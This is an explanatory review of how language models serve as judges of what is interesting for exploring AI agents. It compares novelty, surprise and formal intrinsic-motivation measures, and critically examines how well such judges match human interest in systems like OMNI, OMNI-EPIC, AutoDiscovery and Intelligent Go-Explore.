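# Language models as judges of what is interesting, and how well they match human interest

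## What it means to ask a model whether something is interesting

Some AI agents rely on a language model to decide what deserves their attention. An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a program that plays a game or a simulated robot arm. Most environments offer far more to look at, attempt and remember than an agent has time for, and programmers have struggled to write a rule for what is worth the time, so many now ask a language model instead. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave the usual reason: people write a great deal about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should have picked up their sense of it. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) described asking a language model as the most common way in practice to decide whether a mathematical result is interesting.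 It is less clear how well models' judgments match people's. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) noted that researchers had largely not tested the assumption that models choose goals as people do.

### Four things in a dungeon

Suppose an agent exploring a video game dungeon has to get past a locked door. Within a few minutes, it comes across four things.

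- A wall blocks the corridor and fills most of the view. It stands exactly where the agent's map had it.
- A chest holds a small grey key, the first key the agent has met. Chests in this game have always held something new, so the agent expected something new here too.
- A tenth key, identical to the nine before it, lies in the shadows of a passage that the agent crossed a minute ago and found bare.
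- A screen flickers with random static.

An agent can ask a language model which of several things deserves attention. A model that rates or compares things for the agent in this way is called a judge, and it can be another language model or a separate call to the agent's own model.

At each step, the agent receives an observation from the game, often an array of pixels. Many judges read only text, so they need a caption, a short description of the observation in words. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) took its captions from the dungeon game NetHack, which prints a message on 10% to 20% of its screens. Some of these messages describe dull events, such as bumping into a wall. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used a grid game whose text version produces lines such as "You see a wall 4 steps forward". A judge that can read images does not need captions. *SENSEI*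 (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of game images and asked which was more interesting, then trained a small network to reproduce GPT-4's preferences as a score. In a game much like the one above, that score peaked when the agent picked up the key.

"Deserves attention" can mean several things, which the literature often confuses. Novelty is how unlike anything in an observer's past experience something is. Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the observer's predictions. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, separate the two by mechanism. An observer detects novelty by searching memory and finding no close match, and is surprised when a prediction fails. A driver who has just pressed the unlock button is surprised by a locked car door, though locked car doors are familiar. The paper's better example is a comic piece by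 Peter Schickele that quotes a Beethoven symphony and then switches to a banal ending. Audiences laugh because they expect Beethoven's ending, even though the banal one is far more common. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, builds the same distinction into a model of behaviour. In the model, surprise depends on where the person was and what they did, while novelty depends only on how rarely they have been in the new state.

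Even surprise has no agreed definition. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions. Some measure the mismatch between prediction and observation, the sense given above. Others measure how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs, which is usually called Bayesian surprise.

Salience is how strongly something draws attention or stays in memory, for any reason, including brightness or size. Interestingness is how much something seems worth further attention or effort to a given observer. It is the least precisely defined of the four terms. *Cube Interestingness* (2022) reports that no formal definition is known and uses the property of being of interest to an individual. Zhang and colleagues take "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel.

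Under the circumstances described, the four notions put the four things in four different orders (1 is highest):

| | Novelty | Surprise | Salience | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First key | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tenth key | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Random static | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The static ranks first three times because no two frames of it are alike, any particular frame is extremely improbable, and it flickers. Yet it contains nothing to learn or use, which has been a problem for formal measures of interest for decades. The first key ranks highest on interestingness because the agent has a door to open. Klissarov and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which an agent that starts from nothing has no idea what a key is for, whereas a person knows by common sense that keys are worth picking up. The tenth key adds little to the agent's stock, but how it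 got there still needs explaining.

These orders depend on how the agent stores what it sees. If it stores exact pixels, every frame of static is new, but if it stores only the label "screen of static", the second frame is already familiar. Captions have the same effect on a judge, and they can also remove distinctions that matter. "You see a key" describes the first key and the tenth equally well and omits that the floor was bare a minute ago, so a judge that reads only this caption can't tell these cases apart. A judge can use general knowledge to assess whether keys tend to be worth having, but it can assess whether this key is novel or surprising to this agent only if the prompt includes the agent's history. Klissarov and colleagues compensated for the missing history outside the judge, by shrinking the reward for a message each time it recurred within a game.

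The wording of the question matters too. Lu and colleagues ask whether a state is "interestingly new", which they define in the prompt as novel and either relevant to the task or able to lead to further discoveries. This combines novelty and interestingness in one yes-or-no question, so when the answer is no, the agent's designer cannot tell whether the model rated the state as familiar or as useless.

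### Which model judges, and where its verdict goes

The same model may both act and judge. In Lu and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4 picks the agent's moves and, in separate calls, decides which states are worth keeping. The earlier prompts stay visible, so the judging calls can use the agent's history. The drawback is that the model's errors affect both its actions and its judgments. If GPT-4 mistakes static for a coded message, it will probably make that mistake both when it rates the screen and when it decides how to respond.

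The judge may instead be a different and usually much larger model. Klissarov and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of the 2023 model Llama 2 to compare captions for a far smaller network, the agent, which learned to play a game by trial and error. Llama 2 never played the game, and it made all its judgments before the agent's training began. This saves computation, since the agent can take millions of steps without another call to the large model. But the judgments were fixed before the agent had any experience of its own, and events that bore an expert player may still be useful to a beginner.

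An agent can use a model's verdict in three ways. It can use the verdict to choose what to try next, as when Zhang and colleagues have GPT-3 or GPT-4 pick out the tasks worth practising. It can use the verdict as an intrinsic reward, which is computed inside the agent rather than given by the task, so that training makes the agent seek out whatever the model rates highly. And it can use the verdict to select which events to keep in memory or later recall.

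### Whose interest

Whether something is interesting always depends on who is evaluating it. In a game, a player racing for the exit ignores the tenth key, which a player collecting every object would go back for. Gangloff formalizes this simply. An evaluator *c*, who may be one person or a whole community, assigns a thing *x* the value *I*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is a list of measured features and *w*<sub>c</sub> is a list of weights for how much the evaluator cares about each one. Each evaluator's weights are the sum of a group average, *w*<sub>0</sub>, and a personal deviation, *δ*<sub>c</sub>. If the deviations are small, we can speak of what people in general find interesting, but if they are large, a judge has to match a particular evaluator.

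How much people disagree about what is important varies with the subject. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 18 specialists rate how important it is for a summary to answer various questions about a text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the raters of meeting transcripts agreed with one another at 0.60. Astrophysicists rating the discussion sections of papers in their own field agreed at only 0.16, so there is little shared human judgment for a model to match on those texts.

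In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) collected opinions about mathematics problems from online volunteers with some college mathematics and from competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They leave open which group a model should resemble. A tutoring program might need to match the tastes of its pupils, while a program that searches for theorems might need to match those of research mathematicians.

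What people find interesting can differ from what a particular agent needs to learn. Zhang and colleagues combine the two by telling the judge which tasks the agent already does well and asking what people would typically find interesting to learn next. Molinaro and colleagues point out that matching human goals is not always desirable. A judge that matches human opinion poorly could still direct an agent to useful tasks, which is a reason to measure the match and the usefulness separately.

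### Four kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of a specified group of people. The match can be in average verdicts, the spread of opinion, the reasons given or the choices actually made.

Studies most readily report agreement on averages. Researchers ask many people to rate each item, take the mean, do the same for the model, and compute the correlation between the two lists. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when a rise in one list always goes with a proportional rise in the other, 0 when the lists have no straight-line relation, and −1 when a rise in one always goes with a proportional fall in the other. Some studies correlate ranks instead of scores, which tests only whether the order agrees. *R*², as Mishra and colleagues use it, is the correlation squared. It gives the share of the variation in one list that a straight line drawn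 from the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained. Squaring also removes the sign, so a judge whose ratings ran exactly opposite to people's, with an *r* of −1, would still have an *R*² of 1.

People's average ratings are noisy, which limits how high a model can be expected to score against them. Mishra and colleagues estimated this limit by repeatedly splitting their human raters in half and comparing the halves, which gave an *R*² of 0.72 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.87). The 12 models they tested, including GPT-5, o3 and several from Mistral, scored between about 0.48 and 0.78 against people, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as one half of the raters predicted the other. The comparison used only 18 problems.

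A correlation ignores level and scale. If a judge halves people's ratings and adds 50, it still correlates perfectly with them, but it rates even the dullest thing in the dungeon above 50 out of 100. A correlation can also hide one large mistake. Suppose people's average ratings of twenty things run in even steps from 5 to 100, with the static at the bottom, and a judge copies those ratings exactly except that it gives the static 100. The correlation is still 0.74 and *R*² is 0.55, well within the range of Mishra and colleagues' models. But an agent that goes to whatever the judge rates highest could go to the static, which is tied for first place. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues more generally that one overall correlation between model judges and human labels can obscure important discrepancies.

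A judge's ratings should also match the spread of human ratings. If half of all players rate the tenth key 0 and the other half rate it 100, a judge that answers 50 every time gets the average exactly right but matches no player's rating. Molinaro and colleagues argue that a fully aligned model should resemble people in distribution as well as on average. This may matter little for a single agent, but it matters a good deal for a thousand agents with the same judge, because they will all head for the same room, whereas people would have scattered across the dungeon. Most of the models in Mishra and colleagues' study failed to match the spread of human ratings, even though their averages were respectable.

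A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. If a model rates keys as interesting because keys are important in adventure stories, it will agree with a player who wants to open a door, but it will also give a high rating to a key that fits no door. A judge's reasons therefore help predict how it will rate things nobody has rated yet. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 Olympiad competitors how much various qualities, such as an elegant statement, contribute to a problem's interest, and the answers to each question covered the whole scale. Most of the models gave only one or two of the possible answers to each question, even over 50 attempts. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a rating, in people as well as in models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the range of answers.

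Saying that something matters and acting as if it does are separate behaviours, and *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* measured both in models from 2024 and earlier. The models rated how important various questions about a text were. They also summarised the same kinds of text at lengths from 200 words down to 10, and the researchers recorded which questions the summaries could still answer. The correlation between the ratings and the summaries was 0.56 for the most consistent model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.12 for the least, OLMo. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with specialists' ratings at 0.53, but what it kept in its summaries correlated with them at only 0.25. Part of that drop may come from comparing unlike things, because the specialists wrote no summaries. Even so, a model's answer to "is this interesting?" is an uncertain guide to what it will pursue when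 it chooses for itself.

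## Formal measures of interest and the case for using a language model instead

An agent can also use a formula to score how interesting something is, which was the main option before language models. The formulas need only the agent's records of what it has seen, what it predicted and how well it is doing. Each formula fails in a typical way, and researchers devised several of them to fix the faults of an earlier one.

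### Visit counts and prediction error

The simplest formula counts visits. If *N*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*, a common intrinsic reward is 1/√*N*(*s*), which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This measures novelty, and it works in a small maze where the agent can return to every square. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that in a game with too many screens to revisit, the count depends completely on which screens the programmer treats as the same. Even where counting works, the agent ends up visiting every state equally often and stops learning.

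Prediction error measures surprise. An agent assigns a probability *p*(*o*) to each possible next observation *o* and earns −log₂ *p*(*o*) bits of reward for the one that arrives, so it earns 3 bits for an event with a probability of 1/8. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls building curious agents using this principle in 1990, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with a large error would improve. In follow-up work in 1991, he recognized that an agent rewarded for its errors can watch random noise forever, because noise stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it.

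Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and the flickering screen in the dungeon is an example. One random pixel with 256 equally likely values carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprise in every frame, so a small screen of 64 by 64 such pixels carries 32,768 bits, more than any key or chest. A learnable pattern can cause the same problem if it is too complicated for the agent's predictor, because the prediction error also stays high.

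### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed measuring how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability *P*(*M*) for each hypothesis *M* about the world, sees some data *D*, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out the new probability *P*(*M*|*D*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones:

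*S* = Σ<sub>M</sub> *P*(*M*|*D*) · log₂ [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)]

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a closed box holds a key. It shakes the box, hears nothing, and is now 10% sure. The probability of "key" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "no key" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the Bayesian surprise is 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 2.5 bits.

Prediction error gives a different ranking. If an empty box is always silent, these figures imply that the agent expected silence with a probability of 1/9, so the silence carries about 3.2 bits of ordinary surprise, well below the 8 bits of a single random pixel. But the pixel changes none of the agent's beliefs about the dungeon, so its Bayesian surprise is 0, and Bayesian surprise ranks the box higher.

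Static can still cause Bayesian surprise at first. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells Itti and Baldi's example of a viewer who turns on a television and finds static instead of a news channel. The first frames change the viewer's beliefs about what is on. After that, the viewer expects static, so further frames don't change those beliefs.

The measure's weakness is that someone has to choose the hypotheses. If the agent keeps a separate hypothesis for every value the pixel might take, seeing the pixel shows which one is true, and the Bayesian surprise is 8 bits again. Beliefs about something trivial can also change a great deal, and people seem to enjoy such changes. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, describes an experiment in which people waited in a room with thirty trick pens. Ten always gave an electric shock, ten never did, and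 ten might do either. People clicked the uncertain pens more than the other two kinds combined, though each click taught them only about one pen.

### Learning progress and compression progress

The 1991 repair was to reward improvement instead of error. Learning progress is how fast a learner is getting better at something, and Zhang and colleagues compute it from the agent's success rate on each task. They keep a fast-moving average of that rate, *p*<sub>recent</sub>, and a slower one, *p*<sub>gradual</sub>, and take the absolute difference:

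*LP* = |*p*<sub>recent</sub> − *p*<sub>gradual</sub>|

If the agent now opens locks 40% of the time and the slower average is still 20%, its learning progress on locks is 0.2. (The full version first stretches the scale at low success rates, to favour tasks the agent has only begun to learn.) Because the measure uses the absolute difference, a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly and gets more practice. Tasks the agent has mastered score close to 0, as do impossible ones, and so does predicting static, because the agent never gets better at it.

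Schmidhuber's compression progress applies the same idea to everything the agent has ever observed. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for ways to describe it in fewer bits. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward in proportion to the bits saved. He writes the interestingness *I* of data *D* to an observer *O* at time *t* as

*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*

where *B*, which he calls beauty, is higher the fewer bits the observer needs to describe *D*. An agent that has recorded the paths of a thousand falling apples can replace most of the record with the law of gravity, and the apples are interesting while it is discovering that law. A dark room is boring because the agent soon describes it in almost no bits and can't improve on that. White noise is boring because no description is shorter than the noise itself.

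An agent can find only the regularities that its own compressor can detect, because no general method finds the shortest description of any given data. Schmidhuber gives the example of π. A short program generates all its digits, but a statistical predictor that looks at a limited run of recent digits does no better than guessing, so an agent with that predictor would find π as uninteresting as random noise. Like learning progress, compression progress also has the practical drawback that the agent can measure it only after doing the learning.

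### How well the formulas fit human exploration

If one of these formulas described how people explore, an agent would have less need for a language model to judge what people find interesting. Researchers at Berkeley tested three formulas in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. Du's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (2023), reported the first analysis, and *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) reported a later one. Children and adults watched a video about the controls and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. The researchers scored each player's exploration mainly by the achievements unlocked, such as collecting wood or making a tool, and compared those scores with three quantities.

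- Entropy, −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*), is high when a player spreads the time over many different states.
- Information gain depends on how often the player has already tried the same action in the same state, so each repeat adds less.
- Empowerment is how much the choice of action controls what happens next. It is 2 bits where four actions reliably lead to four different results, and 0 where no action has any effect.

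In the thesis, which covered 51 children and 24 adults, people with higher exploration scores also had higher entropy, empowerment and information gain, except in one pairing that involved information gain. The 2025 analysis found the same relationship for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can raise their information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. But the 2025 analysis also used a new formula for information gain and kept only 26 of the children, none younger than eight, so either change could explain the different result.

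The two relationships that remained don't prove that people pursue entropy or empowerment. The study added up empowerment over all the states a player reached, so anyone who got further in the game would tend to score higher, whatever their motive. A formula can also do badly in practice because the agent approximates or optimises it badly. APT, one of the study's artificial agents, was rewarded for high entropy but reached lower entropy than the other trained agents.

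Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested which formulas correlate with humanlike behaviour in artificial agents. Across four games combined, an agent's similarity to human players correlated at 0.89 with entropy, 0.79 with information gain and 0.66 with empowerment, though the correlation for empowerment ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 between games. Information gain does much better here than in the 2025 Berkeley analysis, but the two results answer different questions, because an agent can resemble people in general without resembling the people who explore best. Neither group tested learning progress, for which there is separate human evidence, and neither compared a formula with a language model's judgment.

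### The argument for a judge

Learning progress steers an agent away from static and from tasks that are too easy or too hard, but an endless supply of tasks remains. An agent that has learned to collect one key may fail at first to collect two, then improve, and so make learning progress. It can then move on to three. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns forever. To reproduce the problem in Crafter, they mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 numerical variants, such as collecting anything from 2 to 10 pieces of wood, and with 1,023 extremely hard tasks.

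Zhang and colleagues expect hand-written rules against trivial variants to fail, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, an agent rewarded for being different can produce endless results that differ only on the surface. People see that collecting three keys is much like collecting two, and a model trained on their writing might make the same judgment without anyone having to define what counts as trivial.

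This argument applies less to compression progress than to learning progress. A compressor that already encodes how to collect two keys needs few extra bits to describe collecting three, so it has little progress left to make. But if the agent has to learn each variant almost from scratch, each one will still count as progress.

### Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language-model judges have worked in practice, but doubt that the approach will generalise. They treat interest as a relation between an object and what a particular learner currently knows. A judge trained on human writing estimates what a person would want to learn next, but the agent may have a very different architecture and knowledge. Using the same model as agent and judge doesn't solve this, because current language models have no special access to what they are about to learn and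 can only assess material as they would for any other learner. It is also unclear whether a model can tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas where people have not yet developed intuitions.

They also criticise the formulas because most of them measure progress the agent has already made, whereas an agent deciding what to study next needs to predict future progress. Their main theoretical result concerns when past progress can be used to make that prediction.

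Imagine an agent that tries to compress a file by searching through more and more complex models of it. Now and then it makes a breakthrough, which is a model that shortens the total description. Let *m* be the complexity in bits of the model behind the latest breakthrough, and *t* the complexity the search has reached since. Leaving out a correction term, the probability of any further breakthrough is about

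2<sup>−(*t* − *m*)</sup>

so it halves with every extra bit of complexity that the agent searches in vain. After a gap of 3 bits it is about 1 in 8, and after 10 bits about 1 in 1,000. Other things being equal, the most promising thing to keep studying is therefore whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, which goes against the common practice of favouring the task with the largest recent gain.

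The result depends on how the world generates its data. It holds if short strings are the most likely, and also if strings produced by short programs are the most likely. If slow programs are also unlikely, the theory predicts almost no further progress. The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. They again found that expected progress fell as more time passed since the last breakthrough. They did not test an agent that learns in an environment, and they expect the full history of progress to matter more in structured domains such as biology.

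The theorem also leaves out what the data are about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that knowledge of content amounts to a choice of prior expectations. An agent that recognises a mathematical proof might expect steady progress, while one that recognises noise should expect to get stuck early. Language models are good at recognising what kind of thing they are looking at, so the framework leaves room for one as a judge, which can supply an expectation before the agent has any record of its own progress.

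Zhang and colleagues already combine learning progress with a language model's judgment. Their system gives each task a sampling weight based on the agent's learning progress, then multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. Learning progress shows what the agent can learn now, and the model judges what is worth learning, so the model doesn't need information about how the agent learns. This combination outperformed learning progress alone.

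It also makes the judge's mistakes serious. If an agent makes equal progress on two tasks and the judge labels one boring, the agent will practise that one about once for every thousand times it practises the other. Du describes a similar risk in a system where Codex, a 2021 model, suggested goals to an agent in Crafter. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du warns that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

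### AutoDiscovery: surprise computed from a model's beliefs

A system can also calculate Bayesian surprise from a language model's stated beliefs instead of having the model judge what is interesting. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this, starting from a dataset without a research question. Agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, propose a hypothesis about the data, then write and run code to test it. The system prompts GPT-4o 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true before it sees the result, and another 30 times afterwards.

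If *k* of the first 30 answers are "true", the system represents the prior belief as the distribution Beta(1 + *k*, 31 − *k*), with mean (1 + *k*)/32. It then adds the second set of answers to the first to get the posterior belief. The Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two distributions, but a result counts as a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5. This requirement is demanding because the first 30 answers still count toward the posterior. If GPT-4o answers "true" 27 times before the test and only 3 times after it, the mean falls from 0.875 to exactly 0.5, just enough to count as a surprise.

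The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree. It extends the branches that have produced the most surprises, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods that used the same reward.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the search with three other rewards. For these, they asked GPT-4o directly whether each hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers. People then assessed 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three people assessing each one. The table gives the hypotheses' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

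| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human rating of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise scores much higher than the other measures on human surprise, though the comparison probably favours it. The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but not whether the result surprised them, so the surprise scores presumably come from comparing those beliefs with the results. That is close to how the Bayesian reward is calculated. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they were online recruits with a master's degree or doctorate in a broad range of technical subjects, and some reported little familiarity with the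 data. The overall score of 0.67 also can't be an average of the scores for the three familiarity groups, because it is slightly higher than all of them (0.62 to 0.66).

When GPT-4o's opinion of what was interesting guided the search, people found the results no more interesting than those of the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too subjective to make a useful automatic reward. But people gave high ratings to the hypotheses from all four searches, which left little room for any reward to score higher. The wording may also matter, because the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a hypothesis was interesting "to you", whereas Zhang and colleagues ask what humans would find interesting.

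AutoDiscovery had a version of the three-keys problem too. It asked GPT-4o for its prior belief without telling it what the search had already found, so a hypothesis that followed from an earlier discovery could count as a surprise again. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured the effect with the newer GPT-5-mini. When they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, the average number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85 to 53. Specialists in each field gave the correction some support, judging that earlier findings already bore on 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

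Correcting the reward in this way did not improve the search, which found almost the same number of genuine surprises as before. To improve it, the team had to change how the system picked its next hypothesis. The new version skipped hypotheses on which earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief, and preferred those least like anything it had tested. Across five datasets, this raised the number of surprises that remained after the correction by an average of 31%.

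## Experiments where a judge chooses what an agent tries next

AutoDiscovery uses a formula to pick its next hypothesis, and the language model supplies only the beliefs that go into it. Other systems ask the model directly what is worth trying next. Researchers have mostly tested these systems by checking whether the agent makes more progress with a judge than without one, which measures how useful the judge is more than how well it matches human interest.

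### Choosing from a list of tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) trains an agent on a long list of tasks and repeatedly selects which ones the agent should practise. A language model, which Zhang and colleagues call a model of interestingness, helps with the selection. They used GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

1. The system measures how often the agent succeeds at each task.
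2. It turns each task's learning progress into a sampling weight.
3. It gives the model a list of the tasks that the agent already does well, and the model labels the other tasks interesting or boring.
4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
5. It draws tasks at random in proportion to their weights, and the agent practises them.

The prompt also contains worked examples, which label repeats of mastered tasks as boring. The labels therefore change as the agent learns. For example, collecting two pieces of wood may go from interesting to boring once the agent can collect one.

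Suppose an agent in Crafter has just learned to collect one piece of wood and has three tasks left: collecting two pieces, placing a table and making a pickaxe. Based on learning progress, their weights are 4, 4 and 1. Without a judge, the agent would spend 44% of its practice on each of the first two tasks and 11% on the pickaxe. If the judge labels collecting two pieces boring, that task's weight falls to 0.004 and its share of practice to less than 0.1%, while the table gets 80% and the pickaxe 20%. The table still gets four times as much practice as the pickaxe, because the judge doesn't rate how interesting each task is.

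Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, in the grid game BabyAI and in AI2-THOR, which simulates rooms in a house. They report that OMNI outperformed both sampling all tasks equally and choosing tasks by learning progress alone.

The make-up of the Crafter list helps explain why. Only 15 of its 1,128 tasks were worthwhile, so an agent that samples evenly gives them 1.3% of its practice. If learning progress removes the extremely hard tasks and gives equal weight to the worthwhile tasks and the 90 numerical variants, the worthwhile tasks' share rises to 14%. If the judge then labels all 90 variants boring, it rises to 99%. Real training is messier, and practice on a dull variant can still help, since the agent needs to collect wood to make a table. But the calculation shows that the judge's advantage depends on how many dull variants the researchers add. With 900 variants, learning progress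 alone would give the worthwhile tasks less than 2% of the practice, while adding the judge would still give them 94%.

Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, without outside raters, and used those tasks to score the agents. The examples in their prompt also showed the model what kind of task they considered boring. The experiment is therefore circular as a test of how well the judge matches human interest, because the judge does well by reproducing a distinction that the researchers drew and partly explained to it. They also ran an "oracle", a judge that always gives the intended labels, but they chose those labels too, as well as the labels in further tests where the redundant tasks were synonyms or compounds of others.

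The experiment is a fairer test of usefulness because the agent still had to learn the worthwhile tasks through practice, and a judge that mislabelled them would have hindered its learning. It is less clear that the judge had to be a language model. The Crafter variants differ only in a number, so a few lines of code could have found them. A language model is easier to justify in environments where nobody can list the trivial variants in advance.

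### Inventing the tasks as well

A fixed list of tasks limits what an agent can learn, so in *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models invent and program the tasks. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, starting with three examples. In each round, Claude 3 Opus reads five learned and five failed tasks from the archive and describes a new one that should be learnable and interesting. It then writes code to create the task in a physics simulator, including the objects, their movements and the reward. One task sends a small robot across a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments.

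Next, GPT-4o judges whether the new task is interesting, given the ten most similar tasks in the archive. Faldor and colleagues added this check because the archive soon becomes too long for the model that invents tasks to read, and because models are often better at evaluating ideas than at coming up with good ones. The system discards any task that GPT-4o rejects and trains an agent on the rest.

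The judge is lenient by design. Under its prompt, it accepts a task that meets any one of five conditions: the task is novel; creative or surprising; fun to watch; not too easy for the robot; or useful according to humans. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only 1. The judge can't have affected that run much, so most of any effect from favoring interesting tasks probably came from the earlier prompt used to generate tasks, which specified that they be interesting.

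The main comparison can't separate these two influences, because the control system dropped both the request for interesting tasks and the judge. To compare the variety of the tasks, Faldor and colleagues first converted each task into a point on a plane, laid a grid over the plane and counted the squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled more squares than the control, a difference they report as statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). But they ran each system only three times, too few for the exact form of their test to give a *p*-value below 0.05, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other. In shorter runs that included training, some of the differences were not significant.

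The long runs behind this comparison did not train any agents and treated every task as learnable, which can hide tasks that don't suit the robot. In one showcased task, the robot has to pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks on a construction site and put them into bins, although according to the prompt for inventing tasks, it can't pick anything up. The code is less strict than the description, since it counts touching an object as picking it up.

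A second comparison, with five training runs per system, counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the agents eventually learned, and that a language model judged interesting. The full system scored higher than the control. Requiring the model to judge the tasks interesting is circular, since it uses one model's judgment to confirm another's. Dropping that condition left the full system's score unchanged, because the model had judged every learned task interesting, and the score was still higher than the control's. This result is better evidence that asking for interesting tasks helps, because it depends on what the agents learned.

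Faldor and colleagues asked fifty people to watch videos of the robot and say whether it had completed its task. The participants' answers agreed with the system's automatic success check 72.7% of the time, which suggests that the counts of learned tasks are rather noisy. The participants did not rate interest, so the study does not measure how well the judge matches human interest.

In one run, the researchers prompted the task-inventing model to produce interesting tasks but removed everything about learnability from the prompt. The agents learned none of the tasks. The new prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks even harder. The result still fits with OMNI, which combines the judge with a measure of what the agent can learn.

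OMNI-EPIC also leaves open whether training on interesting tasks makes an agent more capable in general, because it trains a separate specialist agent for each task. Each new specialist starts from one that has learned a similar task. Agents that started this way learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch. Earlier tasks evidently help with later ones, but both groups trained on tasks that had passed the same judge, so the comparison doesn't measure what the judge contributed.

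### Deciding where to return and what to keep

A judge can also guide an agent within a single task. An agent in a dungeon may pass a promising side door, wander off and never find its way back. Go-Explore, an earlier family of algorithms, avoids this by keeping an archive of states. The agent returns to one of them, explores from there and adds any worthwhile new states to the archive. Programmers had to write the rules for what was worthwhile. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rules were based on whether the agent had reached a new location and how many keys it held.

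Intelligent Go-Explore, by Lu and colleagues, replaces those rules with GPT-4, which makes three kinds of decision.

- **Where to return.** The prompt numbers the states in the archive and asks for the most promising one. The simulator then puts the agent back in that state.
- **What to do there.** GPT-4 chooses each action, and the prompt lists the actions it has already tried from that state.
- **What to keep.** GPT-4 says whether each new state is "interestingly new". In the text adventures, where the archive grows quickly, the system saves every state first and then asks GPT-4 to remove those that are outdated, fully explored or similar to a state that shows more progress.

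The researchers used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and tested the system on three kinds of problem. In Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The system solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, and reached that point 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, a standard method that follows each line of play to its end before trying another.

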